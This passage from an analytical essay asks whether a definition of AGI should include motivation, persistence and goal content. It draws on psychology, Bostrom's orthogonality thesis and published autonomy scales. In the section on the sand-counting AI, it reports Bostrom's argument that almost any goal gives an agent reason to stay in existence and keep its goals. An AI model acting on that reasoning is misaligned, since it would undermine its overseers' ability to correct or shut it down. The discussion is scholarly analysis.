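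*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the same point about behaviour in general, that repeated failure may show a lack of ability rather than a lack of goal-directedness. It therefore also examines models' internal activity to see whether they represent where they are and what they plan to do next. If a model represents a correct plan but doesn't carry it out, it probably doesn't lack the ability to plan.

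Testers can separate ability from motivation fairly well in short tasks, where they can tell the system exactly what to do and see whether it does it. In long tasks, the separation depends on assumptions about what the system could have done.

### Equal scores with different histories

Ackerman's theory suggests a different objection, that a score may mean different things for a person and an AI system. Nadia's high score for history reflects 32 years of choosing to read about it, while a model's score reflects training data that people chose for it.

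For people, a knowledge score is indirect evidence of motivation. In the meta-analysis of typical intellectual engagement, knowledge correlated 0.35 with engagement. Someone whose knowledge is two standard deviations above average should therefore be about 0.7 standard deviations above average in engagement (2 × 0.35), and will probably go on learning. We can't infer this about a model, which could know as much as that person and never seek out another fact. Two AI systems with equal scores may also differ more than the scores suggest, because *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) showed that systems with similar overall performance can have very different abilities and biases.

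Defenders of the omission can reply that Nadia and the model can both explain what caused the French Revolution, and that a definition of present ability needs nothing more. How someone learned a fact affects what else we can expect of them but not whether they know it, so the objection is to using an AGI score to predict how a system will learn or behave. Gignac and Szodorai conclude that the evidence supports "artificial achievement and expertise" more than artificial intelligence, but their doubt is about how well systems handle new tasks, which is a separate problem from motivation.

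Differences in how people and AI systems acquire their abilities weaken one argument for leaving motivation out of a definition of AGI, which is that intelligence tests have worked without measuring it for a century. Psychologists could leave it out partly because everyone they tested had some motivation. A person whose abilities match those of a well-educated adult must have paid attention at school and finished some difficult work. An AI system's abilities don't guarantee that it has any motivation, so a definition that takes motivation for granted, as psychologists could with people, may include systems that have none.

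### Strength, regulation and content

So far "motivation" has covered three separate things. Strength of motivation is how much someone wants to do something. Regulation of effort is how well they manage their work, which includes persisting, checking for mistakes and stopping at the right time. The content of their final goals is what they want for its own sake. The four psychologists' theories cover these unevenly:

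| Theory | Strength of motivation | Regulation of effort | Content of final goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wechsler | Drive, desire to succeed | Persistence | Whether actions are worthwhile (1975 only) |
| Snow | Need for achievement, interest | Action control | Which goals attract people |
| Ackerman | Typical intellectual engagement | – | Which subjects interest people |
| Stanovich | Desire to act for good reasons | Reconsidering a first answer | Broad rationality, which his test leaves out |

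Snow and Ackerman describe which goals and subjects people choose, but don't judge whether those choices are wise. Only Stanovich's concept of broad rationality and Wechsler's late article address whether a goal is worth having. Someone could therefore accept nearly everything these psychologists found about drive and persistence without concluding that an intelligent system must have good goals.

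### A system that waits for instructions

A system could pass every test of ability, including broad assignments such as looking after survey data, but have no motivation of its own to start work and do nothing until someone instructs it. By the three premises, this system is an AGI because it can do everything the definition requires.

Leaving motivation out of a definition of AGI seems right. If an illness left a woman able to solve any problem people gave her but unwilling to start anything herself, her friends would probably say she had lost her drive but not her intelligence. Wechsler might disagree, since he counted drive as part of intelligence.

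Another argument for leaving motivation out is that developers can change how much an AI system does on its own without changing its abilities. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from capability. A developer could write a short program that tells a system that normally waits for instructions to look for useful work every morning. The system would then seem to its users to act on its own, but it would be strange if this program had turned it into an AGI.

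Burnell and colleagues' approach makes this less strange. They recommend testing a whole AI system, with its built-in tools and instructions, because the model inside it is increasingly hard to separate from the rest. They admit that testing the whole system makes intelligence depend on what developers build around the model, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The morning program would then be part of the system, but it adds only an occasion to use abilities that the system already had.

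### Two systems with equal ability

Two systems that can do the same things when told exactly how still differ in how they regulate effort if only one of them checks its work and keeps going after a setback.

Suppose two systems each have a 5 per cent chance of making a mistake at any step of a 20-step task, but only one checks its work. The system that doesn't check completes the task correctly 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). If the other finds and corrects four out of five mistakes, its error rate falls to 1 per cent per step, and it succeeds 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰). On single-step questions, they would score 95 and 99 per cent. A test of such questions would therefore make the systems look almost the same, although one is more than twice as likely to complete the long task correctly.

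Everitt and colleagues tested persistence more directly. They asked models to build a tower of 15 blocks, but the tower fell once it reached a certain height. A model could then give up or build it again. Apart from Google's Gemini models, the models that rebuilt the tower more also tended to be more goal-directed in the other tasks.

By the three premises, the two systems are equally intelligent, provided that the careless one checks its work properly when told to. Stanovich would call the careful one more rational, while Wechsler and Baron would call it more intelligent. Leaving motivation out of the definition matters more here than in the case of the waiting system, because a user can easily instruct a waiting system but may not know that a system has skipped a check or given up too early.

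This is a good reason to measure regulation of effort, though not necessarily to include it in the definition. If a definition did include it, testers could set long tasks without reminding the system to check its work or keep going. They would also have to penalise excessive persistence, such as repeatedly rebuilding a tower that will always fall down.

### A tireless system with a trivial goal

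Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. If this AI also had every ability in the definition, never tired and checked each count, it would be strongly motivated and regulate its effort perfectly, but its final goal would still be trivial.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, with a few exceptions, any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with any final goal. "Orthogonal" has its statistical meaning here, that two properties can vary independently (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2012). By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Such skill is useful for any goal, so he would call a system that had it intelligent even if its final goal were counting sand.

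The main objection to Bostrom's thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent system would realise that counting sand is pointless and stop wanting to do it. One reply draws on Hume, who thought that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right, because even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, a strong enough desire to count sand could outweigh them, or a highly intelligent system might never acquire such beliefs.

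Bostrom also avoids the objection by distinguishing intelligence from rationality. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering unless it will happen on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but says the man could still be intelligent, because he could be excellent at planning how to get what he wants.

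The exceptions to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis are fairly minor. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system that strongly wanted to be stupid, and could modify itself, might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it could be true even if the two were strongly correlated in the AI systems that companies build. This makes it different from the finding that conscientiousness and general ability are almost uncorrelated in people, which is about how often traits occur together.

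If Bostrom is right, a definition of AGI can leave out the content of final goals, but his thesis gives much less support for leaving out strength of motivation or regulation of effort. He also argues that almost any final goal gives an intelligent agent reasons to pursue certain intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and keeping the same final goal. By the same reasoning, a system whose final goal is an accurate count of the sand has a reason to check its work. Regulation of effort, unlike final goals, may therefore depend partly on intelligence, although Sam's case shows that someone can be able to see a reason to check and still not do it.

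Adding drive and persistence to the definition wouldn't exclude the sand counter, which would fully meet both requirements. To exclude it, the definition would also need a standard for which goals are worth pursuing. A definition can include Wechsler's persistence without such a standard, so rejecting the standard isn't by itself a reason to leave persistence out.

### Published views on autonomy

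Researchers who ask whether AGI must be autonomous can mean that it must finish its work without help, start work without being asked, or choose its own final goals. Finishing work without help depends mostly on ability and regulation of effort.

Morris and colleagues state that AGI is "not necessarily synonymous with autonomy". They rate performance and generality on one scale and autonomy on another. A system reaches their "Competent AGI" level if it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The autonomy scale has six levels:

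| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, because people do everything |
| 1 | A tool for minor parts of a task that a person controls |
| 2 | A consultant that does substantial work, but only when asked |
| 3 | A collaborator on an equal footing with a person |
| 4 | An expert that leads the work while people guide it |
| 5 | A fully autonomous agent |

The hypothetical system that waits for instructions would be at autonomy level 2, no matter how capable it was. Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but developers and users can still choose a lower one. They might do so for safety, or because a person wants to learn or to enjoy doing the work.

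The two scales partly overlap. Morris and colleagues require an AGI to have some ability to monitor its own thinking, including knowing when to ask for help. They also assume that a fully autonomous system can act in line with human values without constant supervision, so their highest autonomy level includes good behaviour as well as independence.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks took a similar view of autonomy in a 2026 comment in *Nature* arguing that large language models already have general intelligence, according to an article by Erika Johnson for the University of California. Johnson reports that they think growing autonomy does not make AI systems more intelligent but does make responsible design and governance more urgent. They also try to separate what intelligence requires from what people happen to have because of evolution. For example, they deny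 that intelligence requires the ability to move, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

A similar argument could apply to motivation. Hunger, fear and concern for reputation helped humans survive, and Bostrom points out that an artificial mind needn't have any of them. This is a good reason to leave human drives out of a definition of AGI, but a weaker reason to leave out persistence, which would be useful to almost any system with a long task.

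In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus replies to Chen and colleagues that success on benchmarks doesn't by itself amount to general intelligence, because benchmarks test specific capabilities under controlled conditions. His objection isn't about autonomy, but it is connected to it, because in controlled conditions the tester has usually already decided what needs doing and when to start.

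Unlike Morris and colleagues, *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires autonomy for "Full AGI", along with generality and other measures. But it gives simple office automation an autonomy score of at least 0.95 on scripted work, and a program that follows a script doesn't choose its own goals. The score therefore seems to reflect how much a system can finish without human help. Requiring this kind of autonomy doesn't imply that an AGI must want anything.

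### An omission without a stated reason

Leaving motivation out of a definition of AGI can be defensible even if the people who did so gave no reason. Gignac and Szodorai gave a reason for leaving it out, and Morris and colleagues gave one for rating autonomy separately. Burnell and colleagues gave only a practical reason for setting propensities aside, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave none for leaving out motivation.

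Hendrycks and colleagues list AGI and "Recursive AI" as separate concepts. Recursive AI could, without human input, do all the research needed to build much better AI. This separation fits the view that AGI doesn't have to act independently, but they don't state or argue for that view.

"A Definition of AGI" could adopt Gignac and Szodorai's defence, that intelligence is a maximal capacity, but that defence wouldn't fit its test exactly. About six of the 100 points in the AGI score depend noticeably on what a system tends to do, such as whether it guesses when it doesn't know an answer. To claim that the score measures only maximal capacity, the paper would have to test for those points differently, for example by telling a system to answer only when it is sure. It would also have to explain why GPT-5 was tested in a mode that let the model decide how hard to think.
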